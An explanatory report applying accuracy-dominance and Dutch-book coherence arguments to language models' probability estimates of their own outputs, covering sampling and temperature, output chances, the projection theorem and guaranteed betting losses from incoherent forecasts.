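# Accuracy dominance and Dutch-book coherence as standards for an AI system's probability estimates about its own outputs

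## What is a model estimating when it estimates the chances of its own outputs?

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for each possible next piece and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, each with some probability of appearing. A user can ask the model to estimate these probabilities, such as how likely it is to refuse a request or to recommend one product over another.

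Philosophers and statisticians have two tests for whether probability estimates are rational. Estimates fail the accuracy test, and are called "accuracy-dominated", if some other estimates would be closer to the truth in every possible case. They fail the betting test if someone betting at the prices they imply could accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Such a set is called a Dutch book.

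Accuracy dominance and Dutch-book coherence were developed as tests of human degrees of belief. Steeger's *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) adapts them to estimates of chances in physical theories, especially quantum mechanics. The paper does not discuss AI, so this report goes beyond it when applying its ideas to language models. Applying them requires specifying what a model is estimating when it estimates the chances of its own outputs.

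### From scores to an output

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Vocabularies run to between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token. Scores can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. A setting called the temperature, T, divides the scores beforehand. For a token v with score z(v),

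p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum running over all tokens u.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the tokens' probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At T = 2 they flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As T falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together reach p. The surviving probabilities are then scaled up to sum to 1. The result can depend on whether truncation comes before or after temperature. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) applies temperature first in its main experiments, whereas llama.cpp, a program for running open models, truncates first by default. In the toy example, with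 p = 0.9 and T = 2, truncating first removes the third token, because the other two already reach 0.910. Applying temperature first keeps it, with a probability of 0.186. A description of a sampler that gives the temperature and p is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the order of the two steps.

Aboulalaâ pictures the draw of each token as a dart thrown at a segment of length 1, divided into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. Only the dart is random, because once training has fixed the network's weights, the same text gives the same scores, and the same settings divide the segment in the same places. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

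### Output chances

Users seldom care about the exact string. "Heads", "heads." and "The coin landed on heads" all count as the same answer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) use a parser to sort each full response into an outcome. The output chance of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that the parser sorts into it. Responses that fit no valid outcome go into a single separate category, so the output chances still add up to 1.

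The definition of an output chance includes the parser as well as the prompt and the settings. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask how to classify a response such as "probably heads". No answer is obviously right, and two parsers that classify it differently will give different output chances for heads even though the model is the same.

The sum can also have an enormous number of terms. Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the sum for "heads" covers every line of reasoning that could end in "heads". The probability of "heads" at the end of one particular line of reasoning may be close to 1 even when the output chance of "heads" is a half.

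### Three targets

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" on 80% of draws and "Canberra" on the rest. An estimate attached to "Sydney" could be aimed at any of three things:

- **Which output will occur.** This is 1 if the next draw gives "Sydney" and 0 if it does not.
- **The output chance.** This is 0.8, and it is still 0.8 after the draw.
- **Whether the answer is correct.** "Sydney" is wrong every time.

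So 0.8 is the exact chance that the model outputs "Sydney" and a sensible forecast of the next draw, but it is badly wrong as the probability that "Sydney" is correct. At temperature zero, each output chance is 0 or 1, so knowing the chances is the same as knowing the next output. In one task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), the model must predict the first, second or third word that it would output at temperature zero.

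People most often confuse the chance of an output with the chance that it is correct, partly because they use "calibration" for both. Estimates are calibrated if events given probability x happen a fraction x of the time. As Aboulalaâ points out, the event can be "this token comes next" or "this assertion is true", and calibration on one implies nothing about calibration on the other. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests the two separately, with some prompts about what the model would output and others about its confidence in being correct.

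A gap between a model's chance of giving an answer and the probability that the answer is correct need not be a fault. Wagner and Abend consider a coin with a known bias towards heads and a guesser who wants to be right as often as possible. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a guesser who always says "heads" is right 70% of the time. One who says "heads" on a random 70% of occasions is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The better guesser says "heads" with probability 1 but is correct with probability 0.7. Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what researchers report as overconfidence is a category error, because the two quantities were never supposed to match. Aboulalaâ describes the same pattern as damage: training on human preferences sharpens the distribution without making the answers more accurate. The coin example shows that a gap can be rational, but it would take empirical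 evidence to establish whether the gap in a given model arose that way.

The chance of an event described in the prompt is also distinct from the chance that the model outputs a particular answer. Arabi and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked it for a draw. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678, although it could usually identify the distributions in such prompts correctly. As an estimate of the chance that the model outputs "Heads", 0.005 would be off by 0.673.

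The criteria for judging estimates also have different targets. The accuracy criterion, as applied here, measures how far estimates are from the output chances. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the result of a single event, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The event may be that the model produces a particular output or that its answer is correct. A bet on the next output pays according to what the model produces, while a bet on the output chance pays according to the size of that chance. Someone has to know the chance to settle the second kind of bet.

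### Where an estimate can come from

The most direct way to find the chance of an output is to compute it from the model's token probabilities. That chance is a sum of products of token probabilities, so Wagner and Abend's argument against using them as probabilities of events in the world does not apply here. Arabi and colleagues computed the exact distribution this way for 27 tasks with at most twelve outcomes each. The method requires the token probabilities after temperature and truncation, and a set of responses small enough to add up. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware has these probabilities, but customers of a closed service often do not. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message according to which token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, though one poster still obtained some from GPT-5.1.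 According to *Create chat completion*, a page of OpenAI's technical reference, support for request settings in general varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

Estimating an output's chance by counting requires only the ability to send the same prompt many times. Wagner and Abend mention counting as the usual substitute when token probabilities are unavailable, and Arabi and colleagues mostly drew 500 responses per task. With 500 draws, the estimate for an output with a chance of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.022. Rare outcomes are harder to estimate. An outcome with a chance of 0.001 has about a 61% probability of never appearing in 500 draws, so a count of zero doesn't show whether the outcome is rare or truncation has made it impossible.

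Asking the model for the probability is the easiest method, since it takes only one exchange of text. However, the reply is itself randomly sampled, and the sampling procedure does not ensure that the number in it matches the output's actual chance.

Outsiders may also be unable to choose the settings that define the chance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning is always on. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that requests setting these parameters can return an error on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The output chances of such a model are still well defined as long as the company holds the settings constant, but the user has to estimate them without knowing the settings.

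### Why call it a chance?

Steeger's notion of chance can apply to a model's outputs even though the network's arithmetic is deterministic and sampling usually relies on a pseudo-random number generator. Steeger follows the physicist Richard Feynman, who described the probability of an event as our best estimate of the fraction of repeated observations in which it will occur. For Steeger, the chance of an outcome is, at minimum, the agreed best estimate of its relative frequency in observations of a given sort. People who use this estimate should expect measured frequencies to fall close to it, usually within two or three standard deviations. They do not have to agree on why it is the best estimate or on whether nature is fundamentally random.

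This account fits a sampler well. The weights, prompt, settings and parser fix the sort of observation, and the softmax calculation gives the best estimate. If "Sydney" has an output chance of 0.8, 500 draws should produce it about 400 times, and a count below 373 or above 427 would suggest that the assumed settings are wrong. The figure follows from the program, whereas people have to toss an ordinary coin and agree on an estimate. Someone without full access is still uncertain which sort of observation they are making. For example, they may not know which version of the model they have reached or what temperature it is running at.

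Strict subjectivists deny that there are unknown chances to estimate. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who developed both of the tests that Steeger uses, held that probability is only a person's degree of belief. QBists take the same view of probability in quantum mechanics, and Steeger says that his thesis is not for them. The objection has less force for a sampler than for an electron. De Finetti's own theory covers estimates of any unknown real number, and the sum that defines an output chance is a real number determined by the model's weights, so a subjectivist can estimate it without calling it a chance.

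### Two coins, and the space between them

Steeger uses "estimate" to mean a real number that approximates the actual value of a variable. It need not express a degree of belief or a willingness to bet, and it need not be a value the variable could take. For example, one half is a reasonable estimate of the fraction of heads in three coin tosses, even though three tosses can't produce that fraction.

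Steeger applies this to chances with two coins that look alike. Coin X lands heads with chance 3/4 and coin Y with chance 1/4. Someone shuffles them out of sight and hands one over. A holder who thinks the two coins equally likely can estimate the chance of heads by averaging: 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. A holder who would rather not commit to any degree of belief can toss the coin, take the fraction of heads, and move it to the nearest value between 1/4 and 3/4. One head in two tosses also gives 1/2. Steeger suggests a hundred tosses, but fifty heads in a hundred would be almost six standard deviations from what either coin should produce, and the holder would do better to doubt the set-up. Either way, 1/2 is a reasonable estimate, even though it is certain to be wrong because neither coin has that chance.

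Suppose a company serves two versions of a language model without telling users which one they have reached. One version refuses a certain request with chance 3/4 and the other with chance 1/4. A user may sensibly estimate the chance of refusal at 1/2.

The possible chance assignments are all the ways the output chances could be, given what is known about the model and its sampler. Here there are two. On a plot with the chance of heads (or refusal) on the horizontal axis and the chance of the alternative on the vertical axis, coin X is the point (3/4, 1/4) and coin Y is the point (1/4, 3/4). Both lie on the diagonal where the two chances add up to 1. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, which for two points is the straight segment between them. The estimate (1/2, 1/2) is the midpoint of this segment. The pair (0.9, 0.1) also lies on the diagonal and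 obeys the rules of probability, but it is beyond the end of the segment, so no weighted average of the two coins produces it. The accuracy criterion depends on whether an estimate falls inside or outside the convex hull.

With more dots, the hull is the shape that a rubber band makes when stretched around them. The possible assignments can also form a curve. Take the toy model with scores 2, 1 and 0 again, with no truncation, and suppose that its user knows the scores and not the temperature. Each temperature gives one possible assignment. Averaging the assignments for T = 1 and T = 2 gives chances of 0.586, 0.276 and 0.138, which lie in the hull and match no temperature at all. (At any real temperature, the ratio of the first chance to the second equals the ratio of the second to the third; here the ratios are 2.12 and 2.00.)

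As the temperature falls towards zero, the top token's chance approaches 1 but never reaches it, because softmax gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero. The assignment (1, 0, 0) is therefore outside the convex hull, though points in the hull come arbitrarily close to it. The closed convex hull adds all such limiting points, so it contains (1, 0, 0).

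## When could different estimates be more accurate whatever the true chances are?

If a set of estimates lies outside the closed convex hull of the possible chance assignments, some other set is closer to every one of those assignments. A person can detect this without knowing which assignment is the true one.

Steeger measures closeness by ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If a model's outputs have chances q₁, …, qₙ and someone estimates them at e₁, …, eₙ, the squared distance is

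(e₁ − q₁)² + … + (eₙ − qₙ)².

The estimates are accuracy-dominated if another set of estimates for the same outputs is closer to every possible assignment. Both sets have to cover the same outputs because a shorter list has fewer errors to add up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), estimates of 0.5 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation have a total Brier score of 0.5 whichever is true. Deleting one of them cuts the score to 0.25, even though the remaining estimate is no more accurate.

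The Brier score is the same sum with the result of a single draw in place of the chances. If an output has chance p and someone estimates it at x, the expected Brier score on the next draw is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the estimate, so the estimate closer to the chance also has the better expected Brier score. It may still do worse on any one draw.

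### Estimates that add up to 1.2

Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no", and it puts the chance of "yes" at 0.7 and of "no" at 0.5. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is (0.6, 0.4), which takes 0.1 off each estimate.

| Target | Squared error of (0.7, 0.5) | Squared error of (0.6, 0.4) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" occurs: (1, 0) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| "No" occurs: (0, 1) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
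| Chances are (0.9, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Chances are (0.5, 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For any true chances (p, 1 − p), the squared error is 2(p − 0.6)² for the new pair and 2(p − 0.6)² + 0.02 for the old pair, so the new pair's error is always lower by 0.02.

If the model can also give a response that the parser counts as neither "yes" nor "no", the improvement is at least 0.02. For such a response, the error falls from 0.74 to 0.52.

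### Why the nearest point always wins

The example is a case of the projection theorem. Let C be the closed convex hull of the possible assignments, and let e be a set of estimates outside it. Let |a| be the length of a, and let a·b be the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

1. **C contains a point nearest to e.** Pick any point of C and call its distance from e r. The points of C within distance r of e form a closed and bounded set, and distance, being continuous, has a minimum on such a set. Call the point where it does so π. There is only one, because the midpoint between two equally near points would also lie in C and would be nearer.
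2. **The angle at π is at least a right angle.** Take any q in C. Because C is convex, it contains the point π + t(q − π) for every t between 0 and 1. The squared distance of that point from e is |e − π|² − 2t(e − π)·(q − π) + t²|q − π|². This cannot be less than |e − π|², so 2(e − π)·(q − π) ≤ t|q − π|² for every positive t, however small. Hence (e − π)·(q − π) ≤ 0.
3. **Therefore π is closer to q than e is.** Expanding the square gives |e − q|² = |e − π|² + |π − q|² − 2(e − π)·(q − π), which is at least |e − π|² + |π − q|².

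Replacing e with π therefore reduces the squared error by at least |e − π|² for every possible assignment. In the example, |e − π|² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

No rival g can guarantee a reduction greater than |e − π|². The reduction, |e − q|² − |g − q|², is linear in q because the squares of q cancel. Since π is a weighted average of possible assignments, or a limit of such averages, the average reduction over those assignments equals the reduction at π, or approaches it in the limit. The reduction at π is |e − π|² − |g − π|², which is at most |e − π|², and the reduction cannot exceed its average at every assignment.

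Linearity also shows that no estimate in C is dominated. If g were closer than e to every possible assignment, the reduction would be positive at all of them, and therefore at least zero throughout C. But if e is in C, the reduction at q = e is −|g − e|², which is negative.

### When obeying the probability axioms is not enough

For the two coins, whose chances of heads are 3/4 and 1/4, the estimates (0.9, 0.1) obey the probability axioms but lie outside the convex hull. Projecting them onto the hull gives (0.75, 0.25), which lowers the squared error from 0.045 to 0 for the first coin and from 0.845 to 0.5 for the second. Steeger's method adjusts an observed frequency by the same projection.

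The estimate of 0.9 can still score better on a single toss. If the coin lands heads, (0.9, 0.1) has a Brier score of 0.02 and (0.75, 0.25) has one of 0.125. But the expected score of (0.9, 0.1) is worse with either coin, at 0.42 against 0.375 for the first and 1.22 against 0.875 for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this chance dominance and gives a general theorem, due to Richard Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen. Some alternative to an estimate has a better expected score under every one of the possible chances exactly when the estimate lies outside their closed convex hull.

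Likewise, a user of the company with two model versions who estimates the chance of refusal at 0.9 should lower the estimate to 0.75. The more someone knows about a sampler, the smaller the set of possible chances and the more estimates the criterion rules out. For the toy model with scores 2, 1 and 0, someone who does not know the temperature still knows that the first token is more likely than the second. The estimates (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) reverse that order, and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) beats them at every temperature, by 0.02 plus a fifth of the difference between the first two tokens' chances.

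This assumes the list of possibilities is right. If the company also serves a third version that refuses with chance 0.95, an estimate of 0.9 is much closer to that chance than 0.75 is, so neither estimate dominates the other.

### From de Finetti to proper scoring rules

De Finetti had the central result by 1974. According to Steeger, de Finetti's *Theory of Probability* covers estimates of any real-valued quantities, and the estimates that are not dominated are those in the closed convex hull of the possible values. If the quantities are the truth values of finitely many propositions, the hull contains exactly the estimates that obey the probability axioms. According to Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, de Finetti thought of the squared error as a practical penalty, perhaps paid in lottery tickets.

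In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce turned this into an argument about accuracy for its own sake. He listed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, and the Brier score meets them all. He then proved that for any degrees of belief that break the probability axioms, there are others that obey the axioms and are more accurate in every possible case.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a theorem with simpler assumptions. The theorem covers finitely many events and any score that is continuous, strictly proper and added up over the events. A score is strictly proper if people minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they hold. Under any score the theorem covers, every set of probabilities that breaks the axioms has a rival that obeys them and does better in every case. If a set obeys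 the axioms, every rival does worse in at least one case. The proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance determined by the score, and the inequality in step 3 still holds.

Their worked example involves an event that includes another. Adapted to a model's outputs, let the larger event be that the response contains code and the smaller be that it contains Python code. Someone who gives the smaller event 0.95 and the larger 0.55 has broken the axioms. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 do better in all three possible cases:

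| Response | Penalty for (0.95, 0.55) | Penalty for (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains Python code | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Contains only other code | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| Contains no code | 1.205 | 1.17 |

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) is about which conditions a score must meet for the theorem to hold. In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) study the case of infinitely many forecasts.

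### Why squared distance?

Steeger calls the use of Euclidean distance a substantive philosophical assumption and defends it mainly as common practice. Using a different measure can change which estimates are more accurate. Suppose a model must name one of three colours, and the penalty for each estimate is its absolute difference from the truth (1 if the model names that colour, 0 if it doesn't) instead of the square of that difference. Estimates of 1/3 for each colour have a total error of 4/3 whichever colour the model names, while estimates of 0 for each have a total error of 1. The estimates that obey the probability axioms are therefore less accurate in every case than estimates that rule out all three colours. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*.

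A similar problem arises when the targets are chances. For the two coins, estimates of 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails are off by a total of 1/2 whichever coin it is. No other estimates dominate these under absolute distance, because the two coins' chances are 1 apart and no estimates can be less than 1/2 from both. Under squared distance, estimates of (1/2, 1/2) are closer by 0.125 whichever coin it is.

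The usual reason for rejecting absolute error is that it rewards insincerity. Predd and colleagues consider someone who believes that an event has probability 0.6. Under absolute error, the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.47 for stating 0.65, and it keeps falling as the stated probability rises to 1. Under squared error, stating 0.65 instead of 0.6 raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

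Joyce's own defence relied on convexity, the requirement that if two sets of estimates are equally inaccurate, their average is less inaccurate than either. Patrick Maher replied that Joyce's reasons support only a weaker condition, that the average should be no more inaccurate. Absolute error meets that weaker condition, and Maher proved that Joyce's theorem fails without the stronger one.

In 2016, Pettigrew argued from calibration instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), an earlier edition of the same article, describes the main condition. The calibrated estimate for an event is the fraction that occurred among all events given the same original estimate. The condition requires the inaccuracy of the original estimates to equal their distance from the calibrated estimates plus the distance of the calibrated estimates from the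 truth. If three events each get 0.5 and two occur, the Brier score is 0.75. The calibrated estimate is 2/3, and the two distances are 0.083 and 0.667, which add up to 0.75. Absolute errors do not add up in this way.

According to that edition, Pettigrew's conditions leave only the Brier score, although the 2023 revision credits him with an argument for the wider class of strictly proper scores. Critics ask why the two distances should be added rather than combined in some other way, and why calibration should matter across unrelated claims, such as one about African capitals and one about a tennis player. The second objection has little force for repeated draws from one prompt, because they are as alike as events can be, but the first applies whatever the events are.

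Estimating chances gives a further reason to use squared error. If someone is 60% confident of holding the first coin, the weighted average of the two chances is 0.55, and this estimate has the lowest expected squared error. Expected absolute error is lowest at 0.75, which is the first coin's chance alone. Anyone who thinks averaging is a sensible way to estimate an unknown chance therefore has a reason to prefer squared error, though someone who wanted a median would not.

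### Different scores, different advice

The same estimates are dominated under any score that meets the conditions of Predd and colleagues, but the estimates that dominate them can differ from score to score. For (0.7, 0.5), the choice of score makes little difference. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the projection is about (0.604, 0.396) instead of (0.6, 0.4), and both pairs dominate the original under both scores.

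Konek gives a harder case, with estimates of 0.9 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation. He compares the logarithmic score with the spherical score, which divides the probability x given to what happened by √(x² + (1 − x)²) and subtracts the result from 1. No small change to these estimates is guaranteed to improve both scores. Larger changes don't help if the new pair has to add up to 1, as the ranges of estimates that dominate the original show:

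| Score | Estimates for the claim that guarantee an improvement |
|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.839 to 0.848 |
| Brier | 0.842 to 0.851 |
| Logarithmic | 0.849 to 0.859 |

Aaron Bronfman raised the general objection that if several scores are legitimate and no one alternative is better on all of them, perhaps a person may reasonably keep the original estimates. One reply is that the original pair is still faulty, even without an agreed repair, because it is dominated on every legitimate score, while pairs that obey the axioms are dominated on none. Another is that each person has a single score, which determines which alternatives are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone's idea of accuracy is so specific. This is less of a problem for a model, because its evaluator can choose a score in advance and publish it.

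A different problem arises if some errors matter more than others. The theorem still holds if the weights are fixed, for example if errors about refusals always count double. Ben Levinstein showed that the theorem can fail if the weights depend on what turns out to be true. The weights could vary in this way if, for example, a wrong estimate of the chance of refusal did more harm under one version of a model than under another.

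### When the evidence supports a dominated estimate

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson objected that dominance can conflict with evidence. Konek discusses a version in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and gives probability 0.2 to both heads and tails. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands. But it moves his estimate for heads away from 0.2, which he knows is the true chance.

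Joyce replied that pointing out a better alternative is not the same as recommending it. Joshua's estimates are faulty, and he should fix them by moving to (0.2, 0.8). Those estimates are not more accurate than his current ones in every case, but they have the best expected score. Konek compares moving halfway to (0.5, 0.5) with moving halfway to (0.2, 0.8). The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.545 for the first move and 0.41 for the second.

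The conflict comes from treating the result of the toss as the target and leaving the known chance out of the set of possibilities. On Steeger's criterion for estimates of chances, the only possible assignment is (0.2, 0.8). The convex hull is that single point, so Joshua's estimates project to (0.2, 0.8) and the estimate for heads does not change. The objection therefore does not apply to output chances, provided that the set of possible assignments reflects everything the estimator knows about the chances.

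Another challenge is that beliefs may have virtues other than accuracy. If a more accurate belief could be worse in some other way, showing that a belief is dominated in accuracy would not settle whether it is irrational. Steeger's defence is narrower than Joyce's because it concerns estimates, which are meant to approximate a value. However an estimate is used, its quality as an approximation depends on how close it is to that value.

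### When the better estimate is hard to find

Pettigrew gives an example in which choosing a dominated option is not irrational. A player can take 2 units of value for sure, or name a whole number k and let God choose between paying 2^(k−1) units and paying 2 − 1/2^(k−1). Naming k + 1 pays more than naming k whichever God chooses, so every number is dominated. The only undominated choice is the sure 2 units, which seems a poor choice because a large k could pay far more and would at worst pay slightly less. Pettigrew concludes that a dominated option is irrational only if an undominated option dominates it. Dominated estimates of chances meet this condition, because the projection that dominates them lies in the closed convex hull and is therefore undominated.

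Someone with opinions about thousands of connected claims may have no practical way to find the projection, and critics of the probability axioms question how useful coherence is as a standard for anyone with limited powers of calculation. This objection is weak for a short list of outputs that exclude each other and cover every case, because the estimator can add up the estimates and subtract an equal share of any excess over 1 from each, with a further adjustment if any would fall below zero. The objection is much stronger when the events overlap in complicated ways, or when the possible chances depend on settings that the estimator can't see.

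Moving the estimates only a fraction λ of the way to the projection still reduces the squared error by at least (2λ − λ²)|e − π|² in every case, so going halfway gives three quarters of the guaranteed improvement. In the first example, moving from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.45) reduces the squared error by 0.015, compared with 0.02 for moving all the way. Konek attributes to Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) the general argument that there is always a way to make incoherent estimates less incoherent that is sure to make them more accurate. The same change also reduces how much a bettor could be sure of winning from them.

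Less incoherent estimates can still be less accurate. The pair (0.2, 0.8) is coherent, but if the model answers "yes", its squared error is 1.28, compared with 0.34 for the incoherent pair (0.7, 0.5). The distance from the hull measures the largest improvement that someone could have had for certain, and two people can miss out on the same guaranteed improvement even though one person's estimates are much further from the truth.

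Konek argues that moving towards coherence can even lead to worse decisions. Suppose Joshua can choose between one bet that pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and another that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The second is better for anyone who puts the chance of heads below 1/3. At the true chance of 0.2, it is worth 4.6 on average and the first is worth 3.8. If Joshua goes by his estimate for heads, he chooses the second bet when that estimate is 0.2, but the first, worse bet after moving to (0.5, 0.5). Konek therefore proposes also using strictly proper scores to judge how well estimates guide action, averaging over the decisions a person might face. By that standard, with true chances of 0.2 and 0.8, the slightly incoherent pair (0.2, 0.794) is a better guide than the coherent pair (0.5, 0.5).

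## When do the estimates allow a guaranteed betting profit, and how often do language models' do?

A set of estimates for finitely many events allows a guaranteed betting profit exactly when it breaks the probability axioms, and language models' estimates often do. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about stock returns, one question per session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% to 20% of the money staked, depending on the model.

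### The betting game

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that a cunning bettor could guarantee a loss for someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. De Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), identified degrees of belief with betting prices and called them coherent if they allow no Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees such a loss.

In the betting game, a forecaster announces a probability estimate p for each event, and a bettor then chooses a stake b for each bet. A bet pays b if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the forecaster's estimate sets its price at bp. The bettor buys the bet if b is positive and sells it if b is negative, and the forecaster must accept either trade. The bettor's net payoff on each bet is b(1 − p) if the event happens and −bp if it doesn't.

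In the earlier example, the model must answer "yes" or "no", and the estimates for the two answers are 0.7 and 0.5. The bettor sells the forecaster one bet on each answer, with stakes of −1. The forecaster pays 1.20 for the two bets and gets back 1, whichever answer the model gives.

| Output | Bettor's payoff on "yes" | Bettor's payoff on "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
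| "No" | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.20 |

The stakes total 2 units, so the guaranteed profit is 0.10 per unit staked. If some other response were also possible, the bettor would keep the whole 1.20 when the model gave it, so the guarantee would still hold.

With estimates of 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would buy both bets for 0.90 and collect 1. This profit is guaranteed only if "yes" and "no" are the only possible outputs. If the model can also refuse to answer, the bettor may lose the 0.90, and the estimates are coherent because they leave a probability of 0.1 for a refusal.

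### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem is that if estimates for finitely many events break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the forecaster a loss. The philosopher Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, goes through the axioms one at a time:

- **No probability is negative.** A forecaster with a negative price pays the bettor to take a bet that can't cost the bettor anything.
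- **A certain event has probability 1.** If its price is below 1, the bettor buys the bet and is sure to win. If its price is above 1, the bettor sells it.
- **The probabilities of events that exclude each other add up.** If the price of "A or B" is higher than the prices of A and B together, the bettor sells the bet on "A or B" and buys the other two. The payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps the difference. If the price is lower, the bettor makes the opposite trades.

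John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no Dutch book exists against estimates that obey the axioms. Without the converse, the theorem would give no reason to obey the axioms, since estimates that obey them might also be open to sure losses. Hájek compares using the theorem alone to warning people that they will eventually die if they break a rule, when they will die even if they follow it.

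M-Phi's *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a blog post, proves both directions with a geometric method that it credits to de Finetti. The stakes come from the projection that makes estimates more accurate. Let e again be the estimates, and π the nearest point to e in the convex hull of the possible cases (each a list of 1s and 0s). The bettor uses the differences π − e as stakes. In a case w, the payoff is

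(π − e)·(w − e) = |π − e|² + (π − e)·(w − π).

The last term can't be negative, because the angle at π is at least a right angle. The bettor therefore wins at least |π − e|² in every case. For (0.7, 0.5), the stakes are −0.1 on each answer and the profit is 0.02, which is again 0.10 per unit staked.

To prove the converse, suppose that e obeys the axioms. Then e is a weighted average of the possible cases. For any stakes b, the same weighted average of the bettor's payoffs is b·(e − e) = 0, so the payoffs can't all be positive.

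M-Phi also gives a version in which possible chance functions replace possible outcomes. For the two coins, with chances of heads of 3/4 and 1/4, the estimates (0.9, 0.1) let a bettor sell a bet that pays 1 on heads for 0.9, with an expected gain of 0.15 for the first coin and 0.65 for the second. This is not a Dutch book, because the bettor still loses 0.1 if the coin lands heads, but repeated bets would make money in the long run.

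### How much can a bettor guarantee?

Andrews and Sarkar calculate the guaranteed profit with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Suppose there are n events, with stated probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The possible cases are the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in case j and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is

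ℓ(p) = max over b of min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses the stakes b to maximize the worst-case profit. The total stakes must be limited because a bettor with a Dutch book could otherwise increase the profit indefinitely by scaling up every stake.

This profit is also a distance. For any coherent set of estimates q, compare each estimate pᵢ with qᵢ and take the largest difference. The smallest value that this largest difference can have, over all coherent sets, is exactly ℓ(p). The proof has two parts:

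1. **The profit can't exceed the distance.** Since q is a weighted average of the possible cases, the same average of the bettor's payoffs is Σ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). This is at most the largest |qᵢ − pᵢ|, because the stakes add up to no more than 1. The worst payoff can't be better than the average. Every coherent q therefore sets an upper limit on the guaranteed profit.
2. **The bettor can reach the lowest of these limits.** This follows from the minimax theorem, which allows the maximum over stakes and the minimum over coherent estimates to change places without changing the result.

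For (0.7, 0.5), the nearest coherent pair by this measure is (0.6, 0.4). Each estimate moves by 0.10, the same as the guaranteed profit.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with three of a model's forecasts for a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two estimates add up to 0.7833, 0.0334 less than the estimate for the full range. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each narrower range and sells a third of a unit on the full range makes 0.0334/3, or 0.01113, whatever the stock does. Raising the two smaller estimates by 0.01113 each and lowering the largest by the same amount makes the three consistent.

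True chances obey the axioms, so they are one of the coherent sets in the comparison, and at least one estimate must differ from the true chance by the distance ℓ(p) or more. In the example, at least one of the model's estimates is off by 0.011 or more, though the calculation does not identify which.
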